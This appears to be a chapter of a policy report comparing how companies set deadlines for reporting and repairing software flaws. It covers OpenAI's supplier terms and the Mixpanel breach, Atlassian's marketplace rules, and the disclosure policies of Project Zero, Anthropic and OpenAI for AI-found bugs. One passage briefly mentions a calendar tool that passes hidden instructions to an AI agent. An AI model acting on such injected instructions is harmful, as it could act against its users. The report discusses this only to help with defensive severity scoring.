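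A supplier must reimburse OpenAI for some out-of-pocket costs when a security incident results from the supplier's breach of the measures, up to any limit on liability in the contract. The clause covers steps that data protection law requires or that the two companies agree on, such as letters to affected people, a call centre and credit monitoring. The time OpenAI's engineers spend replacing a faulty component would not normally count. A supplier that reports a vulnerability three months late owes nothing under this clause unless somebody exploits it, although OpenAI might still have an ordinary claim for breach of contract.

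### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025 an attacker stole data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, an analytics company. The case gives only a rough idea of how quickly such notices arrive in practice. Mixpanel measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API product and did not supply a component of any agent. It is also unclear whether the Supplier Security Measures applied to its contract. The attack began with smishing (fraudulent text messages), and neither company mentions a software flaw that someone could have reported beforehand.

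The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) and Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* gives the date Mixpanel publicly disclosed the incident.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Detection | 8 November according to Mixpanel, 9 November according to OpenAI |
| First notice to OpenAI | Neither company gives a date |
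| Mixpanel hands OpenAI the affected data | 25 November |
| Public notice | OpenAI on 26 November, Mixpanel on 27 November |
| OpenAI ends its use of Mixpanel | Announced on 26 November, with no date for the decision |

The two detection dates may refer to different events. Mixpanel gives the date it discovered the text-message campaign, while OpenAI gives the date Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and exported data.

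A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 10 or 11 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but neither company says when, so the notice could have come well within that deadline or many days after it. Even if the notice was prompt, OpenAI waited until 25 November, 16 days after the date it gives for detection, for the data that showed whom to warn. This was the longest delay that either statement documents, and neither the measures nor the 2023 addendum would have limited it. A supplier can satisfy the 48-hour clause with a short email saying that something is wrong. The addendum requires more detail later, including the identity of everyone affected, but sets no date for it. Sixteen days may have been reasonable, since Mixpanel had to go through login and export records across many accounts.

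OpenAI published its statement the day after it received the data. In ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET praised OpenAI for alerting users and cutting ties quickly. The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or chats. On 19 December OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users and that it had notified them along with everyone else.

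OpenAI did not have to prove that anyone had missed a deadline to drop Mixpanel, just as it would not to remove a tool from a directory. But Mixpanel supplied analytics, which a website can work without. The threat of termination is weakest against the vendors whose flaws matter most, such as those that supply an agent's framework or database, because the agent does not work without these components.

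OpenAI also promised to raise its security requirements for all partners and vendors. The general measures had not changed by the following June. The professional services terms and the current code of conduct came later and are stricter on some points, though neither mentions Mixpanel.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) applies to suppliers that handle Google's confidential or personal information. Its deadlines for incidents and serious flaws are longer than OpenAI's, but it also sets a deadline for patches, which OpenAI leaves to the supplier's judgement.

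| Terms | Notice of an attack | Notice of an unused flaw | Repair of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, suppliers in general | 48 hours, on suspicion | Promptly, or 48 hours under the code if material | 60 days for hosted services, or a report of the remaining risk |
| OpenAI, professional services | 24 hours, on reasonable suspicion | Required for material flaws in dependencies, with no time stated | 15 days if critical, 30 if high |
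| Google | 72 hours, on reasonable certainty | When the supplier cannot repair it in time | 90 days if material |

Google's clause on correcting vulnerabilities lets a supplier fix a flaw without telling Google unless the fix will be late. Google therefore receives fewer minor warnings, but for up to three months it may not know that a serious flaw exists. Google does more for outside finders by requiring suppliers to publish a contact for security reports and respond to them. Its patch rule would also help with components like calbridge, because a supplier must install any patch that the issuer rates above low severity within one month of release. A supplier using calbridge would have until 20 May to install the version that Ines released on 20 April. Google must approve in advance any third party that will handle its protected information, and the supplier must bind that company to the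 same obligations.

Late notice can also cost a Google supplier money. Under a supplement for large outsourcing contracts, a supplier that fails to notify Google in connection with an incident must pay for investigating and remedying it. When vetting a new vendor turns up problems, Google expects the vendor to deal with critical ones before the work starts and high-severity ones typically within 90 days after it starts.

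OpenAI sets its shortest repair deadlines for consultants, even though a flaw in a hosted component could expose far more people. A likely reason is that consultants mostly install patches that others have written, while component vendors have to write their own. That would justify giving vendors more time, but not omitting a final deadline.

Microsoft relies more on its purchasing system. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires enrolled suppliers to attest every year that they meet its data protection requirements, and those that provide AI systems also need independent confirmation. A supplier that falls out of compliance gets a red status, which blocks new work. Microsoft's 2024 edition of the requirements, since replaced, defined a "Data Incident" to include both actual breaches and security vulnerabilities in how the supplier handles Microsoft's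 data. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, summarises the duty as notice "without undue delay" in both cases and gives no number of hours. Treating the two alike avoids the gap in OpenAI's measures, which set a deadline for reporting an attack but not for reporting the flaw that made it possible.

Anthropic does not appear to publish general security terms for its suppliers. Its *Claude Partner Network Agreement* is for companies in its partner programme, not those it buys from. Anthropic's private supplier contracts may well contain similar deadlines, but a component vendor would learn of them only when negotiating a contract.

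## Atlassian's repair deadlines for marketplace apps

Atlassian makes the project tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence. Since 2012 it has run a marketplace where outside developers offer apps that extend them. Atlassian counted more than 1,000 of these developers some years ago, and *Atlassian strengthens Marketplace security with Bugcrowd*, a customer case study, refers to thousands of apps. Most are ordinary business software rather than parts of AI agents, but the marketplace is a useful precedent because Atlassian sets repair deadlines in days or weeks and penalises developers who miss them, while Anthropic asks only for "reasonable timeframes" in its directory.

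The deadlines are contractual, though developers don't negotiate them. Under the Developer Terms that Atlassian (2025) issued in December, developers agree to meet the deadlines in the company's security requirements for repairing every vulnerability that Atlassian identifies to them. In those requirements, Atlassian tells developers to follow its *Security Bug Fix Policy*, a web page that lists the deadlines. Atlassian can therefore shorten a deadline by editing the page, as it did in March 2026.

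### Deadlines by severity and hosting

The repair deadline depends on the flaw's CVSS score and on who runs the app. Cloud apps run on servers that the developer or Atlassian operates, while customers download Data Center apps and run them on their own servers.

| Severity | CVSS score | Cloud apps | Data Center apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0 or above | 10 days | 12 weeks |
| High | 7.0 to 8.9 | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
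| Medium | 4.0 to 6.9 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Low | Below 4.0 | 25 weeks | 25 weeks |

These are calendar days, since Atlassian's *Marketplace Security Enforcement Policy* also gives the four-week deadline as 28 days. A cloud developer has 28 days to repair a flaw scored 8.9 but ten days to repair one scored 9.0.

Atlassian's *Raising the bar on Marketplace cloud app security* announced the cloud deadlines and says they match those Atlassian sets for its own products. New tickets showed the deadlines from 1 March 2026, but there was no penalty for missing one until 1 September, so developers had six months to adjust their staffing and releases.

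The policy doesn't explain why it treats Data Center apps differently, but fixing them does involve different work. A cloud developer corrects the running copy, and Narva's *Support, Licensing & Data Security* says its customers will receive most cloud updates automatically. A Data Center fix has to work with whichever version of Jira each customer runs. For its own customer-hosted products, Atlassian issues separate fixes for every long-term support version that hasn't reached end of life, and for all feature versions from the previous six months. The twelve weeks end when the developer releases the fix, so they don't include the time customers take to install it. The allowance is easier to defend for medium flaws than for critical ones. Preparing several versions takes time, but a developer could presumably do it faster for a flaw that exposes a whole company's files.

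### The shared tracker

Atlassian records flaws in marketplace apps in a single Jira project called Atlassian Marketplace Security. It learns of them from an automatic scanner, reports from customers and developers, reviews by its own security staff, and bug-bounty programmes in which developers pay finders through the company Bugcrowd. The scanner is particularly useful for components like calbridge because it also looks for outside libraries with known critical or high-severity flaws. If Dayhold sold a Jira app containing an old copy of calbridge, a ticket could alert it to Ines's fixed version even if nobody at Dayhold had read her advisory.

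Every app must have at least one named security contact with an account on the tracker, and Atlassian may remove an app that has none. The contacts get an email about each new ticket. A ticket describes the flaw, usually with steps to reproduce it, and gives its score and due date. According to Atlassian, only its own staff and the developer's can read the ticket. Someone who finds a flaw in a marketplace app can report it to Atlassian, which already knows whom to contact, whereas the finder of the calbridge flaw spent ten days tracing the code to Ines.

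For most tickets, the repair period starts when the flaw enters the tracker. For bounty reports, the developer first has two weeks to accept or reject the finding, which Bugcrowd's engineers have already reproduced and confirmed to be within the programme's scope. If the developer doesn't reply, Atlassian treats the report as accepted and the repair period begins. A developer who rejects a finding must explain in the ticket why it is not a vulnerability or why the risk to customers is acceptable.

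The rules are less clear about flaws that developers discover themselves. Atlassian says developers don't have to report every one, and suggests opening a ticket mainly when they want help or a record. But the Developer Terms require notice of a "Security Incident" within 48 hours, and define the term to include any actual or suspected vulnerability in the app. The enforcement policy shortens the limit for incidents to 24 hours. If attackers have broken into an app, its developer should clearly meet the shorter limit. If no one has exploited the flaw, Atlassian's instructions allow the developer not to report it, but the Developer Terms seem to require notice.

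### A critical flaw in March 2027

Suppose Dayhold sells a cloud calendar app for Jira, and the app has an attachment fault with a severity score of 9.1. If Atlassian's security staff find the fault and open a ticket on 1 March 2027, the repair is due on 11 March. Suppose instead that a bug bounty researcher reports it, Bugcrowd validates the report on 1 March, and Dayhold never replies. Atlassian then treats the report as accepted on 15 March, and the repair is due on 25 March.

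| How the flaw arrives | Repair period starts | Repair due |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket from Atlassian's staff | 1 March | 11 March |
| Bounty report that Dayhold accepts on 3 March | 3 March | 13 March |
| Bounty report that Dayhold ignores | 15 March | 25 March |
| Ticket for a Data Center version of the app | 1 March | 24 May |

Dayhold gets 12 more days by ignoring the report than by accepting it on 3 March. Ignoring it may hurt Dayhold's reputation, because Atlassian's *Marketplace Security Bug Bounty Program* requires vendors to answer within two weeks if they want to show the bounty programme on an app's listing. The starting date is also open to argument, because the bug fix policy counts the two weeks from discovery, while the bounty rules count them from Bugcrowd's validation. If Bugcrowd had taken until 5 March to validate the report, the due date under the bounty rules would be 29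 March.

Some developers fix flaws much faster than the policy requires. *Security vulnerability notice* (Brook, 2026) describes a flaw scored 7.6 in a mail-handling app for Jira made by Brook's company, The Plugin People. The company received the report through the public bounty programme on 20 January 2026 and released a fix on 29 January. The current policy would have allowed four weeks from acceptance. The company told customers on 30 January and gave them the ticket number to quote if they contacted Atlassian.

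### Extensions and penalties

Atlassian considers requests for more time on five grounds: the patch would break something for customers, Atlassian's own platform caused the flaw, the patch depends on a change to that platform, a third party is blocking the patch, or the risk has changed. It decides each request individually and may refuse. Dayhold could cite the third-party ground while it waited for Ines to repair calbridge.

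The penalties for a missed deadline depend partly on badges, the marks of trust that Atlassian awards to some cloud apps. According to Atlassian's *Changelog*, the main security badge, Cloud Fortified, ends on 31 December 2026, and a new badge, Atlassian Enterprise Certified, replaces it.

| Overdue flaw | Cloud app | Data Center app |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Atlassian hides the app | Atlassian hides the app |
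| High | With a badge: loses it on the first day and is hidden after more than 15 days. Without one: hidden on the first day | Atlassian hides the app |
| Medium | Same as high, but only once three medium flaws are overdue | Hidden once three are overdue |
| Low | Same as high, but only once four low flaws are overdue | Hidden once four are overdue |

An app can therefore have two medium-severity and three low-severity flaws overdue without a penalty, provided its developer keeps in touch. If the developer neither answers for 90 days nor makes a clear effort at repair, Atlassian hides the app anyway. The thresholds keep small teams from losing sales over a trivial bug. They also rest on the assumption that minor flaws stay minor, although attackers sometimes combine several to do serious damage.

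Hiding an app keeps new customers from finding or installing it, but existing copies still work and still contain the flaw. Stronger measures depend on a threat assessment, which Atlassian performs for critical and high-severity flaws during the repair period. The assessment covers how easily attackers could exploit the flaw, the timing and the effect on customers. If the app fails the assessment, Atlassian may notify customers or, in the most extreme cases, pause the app, which disables it for everyone. During an active attack, Atlassian may suspend an app immediately. For severe or repeated breaches, it can also end the developer's marketplace agreement.

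When Sitecore, another software company with a marketplace, suspends an app for breaking its policies, the app immediately stops working in every organisation that installed it. Customers must reinstall it after the developer resolves the problem. This protects existing users better than hiding the app does, but it interrupts their work.

### Compliance and developers' complaints

Atlassian has a transparency page listing apps that it has hidden and that have a vulnerability more than 90 days old. It updates the page about every two weeks. One version lists 171 apps, 144 of them cloud apps. Several use AI, including CodeAnt AI's code review assistant and a "Security Review Agent" for Rovo, Atlassian's own AI product.

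The list doesn't show how many developers meet their deadlines, because it omits apps that were repaired after being hidden briefly and gives no total for comparison. It also leaves out severity, the number of users and the length of the delay, so a customer who finds an app there has to ask its developer what is wrong. If the marketplace holds thousands of apps, 171 is a small share, but hiding these 171 has not yet led their developers to repair them. Many of the developers may have abandoned their apps, in which case losing new customers would hardly matter to them.

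Atlassian has since begun to look for abandoned apps directly. Under a rule it announced in June 2026, it reviews any cloud app that has gone more than 18 months without a new version, and the developer must either publish an update or confirm that it intends to keep the listing.

Developers have objected less to deadlines than to how Atlassian runs the system. In January 2026, one developer reported that a fresh installation of an Atlassian library for building apps contained 24 known vulnerabilities, two critical. Atlassian had flagged one of that developer's apps because of such flaws, then dropped the matter when the developer pointed out where they came from. The second ground for an extension covers this situation, but the developer still has to investigate and make the case.

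In 2023, developers responding to Atlassian's *Upcoming changes to Data Center App Security process* complained that they could not run Atlassian's scanner themselves, so they could not predict which tickets they would receive. One warned that reacting to its results would be time-consuming for smaller vendors. Atlassian replied that the scanner's findings differed from those of common tools in about 2% of cases, and that it was meant to catch developers who did no scanning. Atlassian postponed the start to mid-August but didn't release the scanner.

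The most serious complaint concerns the volume of vulnerability reports. Atlassian required the bounty programmes it manages to be public, or scheduled to go public, by 30 June 2026. Remie, in *Marketplace Partner Program clarification required*, argued that Atlassian had never clearly told developers that their partner status depended on this. A participant in the same discussion called it perhaps the worst possible time to open the programmes, because AI models could produce more findings than developers' staff and bounty funds could handle. Atlassian's *A retrospective on the Marketplace Bug Bounty Blitz* reports that human testers had already found 430 valid vulnerabilities in six weeks, in programmes run by 61 of the 63 participating developers.

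Atlassian tries to control the flow of reports. According to its *Making your Bug Bounty Program Public*, only three programmes go public each week, and none may do so with more than three critical flaws outstanding. But a large number of valid reports is not one of the five grounds for an extension, so a developer who received twenty critical tickets on the same day would have ten days to repair them all.

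### Applying the deadlines to agent tools

The severity scale would work for a flaw like the one in calbridge, but less well when the damage depends on what else the agent can do. A calendar tool that passes on hidden instructions may be fairly harmless in an assistant that only reads appointments, but dangerous in one that can also send email. The tool's developer can't know which assistants will use it, so a score for the tool alone could put the same flaw in either the ten-day or the twelve-week group. An AI developer could address this by scoring each flaw according to how it affects its own assistant, though a vendor listed in two directories might then have two deadlines for one repair.

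Remotely hosted tools are similar to Atlassian's cloud apps. Under a 2021 version of Atlassian's marketplace agreement, developers who hosted their own apps had to submit only a file describing the app, not its code. An AI developer is in much the same position with a remote MCP server. Atlassian's scanner checks daily whether a flaw it found is still there, and closes the ticket within 24 hours of a successful repair. This works if the flaw is visible from outside. If it can be seen only in the server's own code, the platform has to rely on the vendor's word or ask the finder to test again, and a later change could bring the flaw back without anyone outside noticing. The 18-month rule would also need adapting, because a vendor can repair a hosted server every week without publishing a new version of its listing.

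It is harder to know whether an AI developer would remove a popular tool. Atlassian's list includes apps with familiar names, such as "Zoom for Jira & Service Desk" and "Freshdesk for Jira", but it has no user numbers, so it doesn't show that Atlassian hides apps many customers depend on. Apps with badges also get 15 extra days before Atlassian hides them for a high-severity flaw. Fixed penalties make the decision easier because the platform can point to a date instead of defending a judgement about one vendor. However, the only penalties Atlassian sets in advance leave existing users exposed. It decides case by case whether to disable an app, and an AI developer would face the same decision over a calendar connector that its users rely on every day.

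## How Anthropic and OpenAI report flaws in other people's software

Atlassian can set repair deadlines because its developers accepted a contract that includes them. Anthropic and OpenAI also use their models to look for flaws in software whose makers have no contract with them, including open-source programs like calbridge. Each company has published a policy on how it handles the flaws it finds, but as with other finders' policies, the vendor has not agreed to it.

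The policies hardly bind the companies that wrote them either. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* mostly describes what the company aims to do and lets it deviate from those aims for various reasons. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that it "does not create a contract".

### Google Project Zero's 90 days

The best-known policy of this kind is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. A vendor has 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details that day. A vendor that expects to finish within another 14 days can ask for a grace period, and the details then come out on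 day 120. For actively exploited flaws, the deadline is seven days, with a grace period of three.

Google Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Keeping a flaw secret for that long is safe only if nobody else knows about it, and the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same flaws. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. It has made only ten exceptions to its deadlines, including one of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. These figures don't show how fast vendors would have worked without a deadline, although the team saw one vendor's response time improve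 by 40% over seven years.

One objection to publishing an unrepaired flaw is that it helps attackers. Google Project Zero answers that the short-term effect is neutral, because its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws an attacker would need, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute. That answer is less convincing for calbridge, where a single invitation is enough to overwrite a user's files. It also depends on reports being hard to turn into attacks, which may become less true as AI models improve.

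In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing reports within about a week of sending them. The announcements give the vendor's name, the product, the date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) attributes much of the delay in protecting users to the "upstream patch gap", the time between a vendor having a fix and downstream companies adding it to their products. If Project Zero had reported the calbridge flaw on 11 March, Brackwell could have known by about 18 March that a fix was on its way, instead of finding out on 20 April.

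Attackers can read the same announcement. Project Zero considers it of little use to them, because all complex software has flaws. But calbridge is a small program, so an attacker who knew it had a serious flaw would have little code to search. The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that vendors had not fixed by the deadline. Five were in Android and Pixel products made by Google, the team's own employer.

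### Anthropic's deadlines from 2027

Anthropic's policy covers open-source software and closed-source software that the company has permission to test. Anthropic's directory terms give it permission to test listed tools, so the policy arguably covers Dayhold's connector too. If so, Anthropic would aim to tell Dayhold about a flaw as soon as possible, which the directory terms don't require.

Anthropic used a 90-day disclosure deadline throughout 2026. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, which it published on 16 November 2026, shortened the deadline for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline.

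| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Extension for a vendor close to a fix | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 7 days, plus up to 7 | 7 days, plus up to 7 |
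| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 30 days | 45 days | 30 days |

If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to refer the case to an outside coordinator, and will publish when the deadline expires. The old policy allowed 30 days for a reply.

Anthropic's policy gives two timelines that seem to conflict. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 or 45 days "or after a patch is released, whichever comes first", but it also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, pointed out the same apparent contradiction in the earlier version and argued that it made the real deadline hard to work out. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic first discloses only that a flaw exists and which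 version fixes it, and later explains how the attack works. The policy doesn't define what the first disclosure would contain, but it would presumably resemble an ordinary advisory.

Anthropic says it made the change because AI models can now help write fixes, and because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic gives no figures for this rising rate of rediscovery, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides some outside evidence, with a count of 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

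If somebody else has a one-in-five chance of finding a given flaw each month, the flaw has an 80% chance of staying private for one month but only about a 51% chance of staying private for three. A 90-day deadline looks generous under that assumption. However, a shorter deadline reduces the danger only if it leads to an earlier fix. By day 30, there would be a one-in-five chance that somebody else knows about the flaw. If Ines is already working as fast as she can, publishing it then would tell everyone without speeding up the fix.

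Anthropic will agree a longer timeline with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a specification. The specification exception matters for agents because it would cover a flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself, though not a flaw in a single MCP server. When many projects share the same mistake, Anthropic aims to notify all affected maintainers before publishing, but its policy gives no date for this.

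### A report to Ines on 5 January 2027

Suppose Anthropic finds the attachment flaw in calbridge, rates it high and sends Ines a report on 5 January 2027. The table shows when Anthropic would aim to publish under its own rating and under a medium rating from Ines.

| What happens | High severity | Medium severity |
|---|---|---|
| Ines never replies | Referral to a coordinator from 20 January, details on 4 February | Ines has given no rating |
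| Ines replies, but has no patch by the deadline | Details on 4 February | Details on 19 February |
| Ines is making progress and gets an extension | Details on 18 February | Details on 5 March |
| Ines releases a patch on 1 February | Full technical details on 3 March | Full technical details on 3 March |
| Attackers are already using the flaw on 5 January | Details on 12 January, or 19 January with an extension | The same |

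In the original example, Ines needed 40 days from the report to the fixed version. At that speed she would finish on 14 February, ten days after the 30-day deadline. An extension or a medium rating would give her enough time. If Anthropic had sent the same report on 31 December 2026, she would have had until 31 March.

The medium rating gives Ines 15 more days because Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. This gives maintainers a reason to lower ratings, and the policy doesn't specify how late they can do so. Such disagreements are common. Among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If that pattern continues, about two in five reports would move from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one. Anthropic attributes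 the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude has no access to. That is plausible, and Ines has better information than a model about whether people use her attachment feature, but it would be hard to tell whether a maintainer lowered a rating because of such knowledge or to get more time.

If attackers are using the flaw, the seven-day target applies even if the maintainer lowers its rating. The policy doesn't define when the seven days start. If evidence of an attack emerged on 20 January, seven days from the report would already have passed, so Anthropic would presumably count from that date and publish on 27 January.

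A shorter wait after a fix can leave some users exposed when the details are published, as in the row with the patch on 1 February. Marlo's last user installed the repaired version 35 days after Ines released it. The same delay would leave that user exposed until 8 March, five days after Anthropic had explained how the attack works. Under the old 45-day wait, Anthropic would have published the explanation on 18 March. The difference may be smaller for open-source software, because anyone can read the corrected code as soon as it is public. Google Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix.

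### OpenAI's policy without a deadline

If OpenAI had sent the report, none of those dates would exist. OpenAI does not "commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer has explicitly agreed. Without consent, it may still publish in these circumstances:

- it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw;
- contacting the vendor may be futile, for example because nobody responds;
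- the vendor is unlikely to act properly, or has not acted with appropriate diligence;
- publication is essential to protect the rights, safety or property of OpenAI, its users or others, or the public interest;
- the law requires it.

OpenAI may also publish if timelines shift, or if the two sides differ materially about severity or patching. A disagreement that would give Ines 15 extra days under Anthropic's policy could therefore lead OpenAI to publish against her wishes. OpenAI's list of conditions is broad enough to justify publication in almost any case that has gone badly, but it doesn't specify how many days of silence count as unresponsive or how slow a repair can be before it lacks diligence.

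OpenAI can also tell outside bodies, including national computer emergency teams and CISA, about a flaw without the vendor's consent. A member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software and involves the relevant staff if it does. This lets OpenAI protect itself while the flaw is still secret. Project Zero restricts its reports more tightly, and other Google staff typically don't see a report on another company's software until it is public.

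OpenAI's outbound policy is well suited to components that OpenAI depends on, because it covers flaws that staff discover while using outside software as well as those found in code reviews. OpenAI's supplier terms don't require OpenAI to tell suppliers about flaws in their products. The outbound policy makes such a warning likely but not enforceable.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes the open-ended approach as deliberately friendly to developers. The company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. Anthropic starts from much the same trend but reaches the opposite conclusion, because it is thinking about how long a flaw stays secret, while OpenAI was thinking mainly about repair time. OpenAI also wrote in June 2025, before either company had much experience of reporting flaws in large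 numbers.

A case from autumn 2026 supports both of them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to deal with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The team Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and the security company Wiz independently discovered and reported both, so rediscovery is a real problem. But the work, which included preparing protections before the flaws became public, took longer than the 44 days that Anthropic's new policy would allow for a critical flaw with a full extension. Anthropic could have used its exception for software that is hard to update, but a vendor could not count on that in advance. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage response plan from the PHP case, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

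OpenAI's policy is easier for Ines as long as she keeps responding. Brackwell might prefer Anthropic's because its deadline limits how long a maintainer can leave a known flaw unrepaired in a product that Brackwell sells. Brackwell has no contract with Ines that sets such a limit.

### How to read 629 patches

According to its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of them (about 12%), up from 421 in early September.

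Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, about 71%, so they were not ignoring seven in eight. Many of the rest may have been new. According to VulnCheck's figures, the public ledger behind the dashboard grew from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, so the entries don't show exactly when each report was sent, but a flaw reported in late October could hardly have been patched by 2 November.

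Some reports will never lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without the outside review that the others received, and warns that these may include false positives. A maintainer may already know about a confirmed flaw or not intend to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Maintainers can also fix flaws without telling Anthropic, so its count can miss some patches.

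The total number of reports can also fall. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total was lower in November than in October because the company had stopped counting many duplicates among its own findings. Removing them raises the percentage repaired without any new repairs. A proper repair rate would be the share of reports of the same age, such as all valid ones sent in June, that led to a patch within 30, 60 and 90 days. Measurements of repair times in agent software come closer to this.

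A much lower figure also circulated in November, from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software with its strongest models. The 217 fixes come from the ledger, which identifies a finding only after its disclosure period has ended. This probably explains much of the difference from the dashboard's 629. The 37,966 findings are candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before any review. Maintainers had not been told about most of these, so they can't be blamed for leaving them unfixed.

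The ledger deserves some credit for making a one-sided policy checkable. Each entry contains a hash, a short code that Anthropic computes from the full report. When the report becomes public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text since it listed the entry. The published report includes technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw, so publishing it before a patch is a serious matter. Until publication, the entry doesn't name the software, so Brackwell could not learn from it that calbridge had a flaw awaiting repair, though it would have learned this from Project Zero's early announcements.

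### Reports that stayed secret past the deadline

VulnCheck's strongest criticism concerns whether Anthropic meets its own disclosure deadlines. In June 2026, Garrity found ten undisclosed findings in the ledger that were already past the 90-day deadline, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. He called the following 30 days a test of whether Anthropic would follow its own policy. The ledger had opened on 22 May, and Garrity reported that it was first updated only in early September, so Anthropic could not have disclosed any of the 168 there by their deadlines. He also found that the publication dates in the updated ledger didn't match when the findings actually appeared.

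Some of these delays may have been legitimate. The policy allows extensions, and a patch released shortly before the deadline further delays publication of the technical details. But outsiders couldn't tell which findings had an extension, because an unpublished entry doesn't name the project or explain its status.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's later findings and had received no reply when the article appeared on 11 November. Five days later, in its announcement of the new deadlines, Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the 90-day deadline. It didn't mention VulnCheck, say how many reports were overdue or explain why it had held them. It gave the maintainers 30 more days before it would publish. For a maintainer who received that notice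 on 16 November, the extension ends on 16 December 2026. The announcement doesn't mention overdue reports of medium or low severity.

Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already outlasted a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the new one. That is a problem for Anthropic, because a deadline the vendor never agreed to works only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. Project Zero's deadline is believable because it has made only ten exceptions in more than 2,000 cases. Anthropic has so far shown maintainers that its 90-day deadline can run considerably longer. It may have had a good reason, since publishing many unrepaired flaws in volunteers' projects at once could do real harm, but that reason will still apply when the 30-day deadlines start to expire in February.

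The glossary does resolve another of VulnCheck's complaints. Garrity questioned how the share of findings confirmed as real could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals increased. Anthropic counts duplicates as real because the percentage measures only how many findings outside reviewers could confirm, not how many reports were useful to their recipients.

### Review, pacing and suggested patches

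A 30-day deadline is more realistic if the report is well prepared. In the March example, Ines spent ten days on triage before she could start the repair. Anthropic generally has a human security researcher confirm each finding before it goes to a maintainer, and labels findings that came from AI. Six outside firms do most of this work. They reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write the report. OpenAI also has a security engineer review every report generated by an automated system, and its reports typically include the affected versions and steps to reproduce the flaw.

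Unreviewed findings show why human review matters. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic for such findings, and its OSS Scanner service sends them automatically to projects that enrol. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. VulnCheck attributes these reports to OSS Scanner and counts 19 of the first 34 as rejected, six as confirmed with low severity and nine as undecided. A volunteer who had 30 days for each of those reports would spend much of the time on flaws that don't exist. The new deadlines don't apply to findings without human review, and the announcement doesn't give another deadline for them.

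Review is slow, though. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says it holds many confirmed flaws that it has lacked the capacity to report. If rediscovery is as likely as Anthropic believes, someone else could also find those flaws before they are reported. The policy gives Ines 30 days from when she hears of a flaw, but it doesn't limit how long Anthropic can know about the flaw before telling her.

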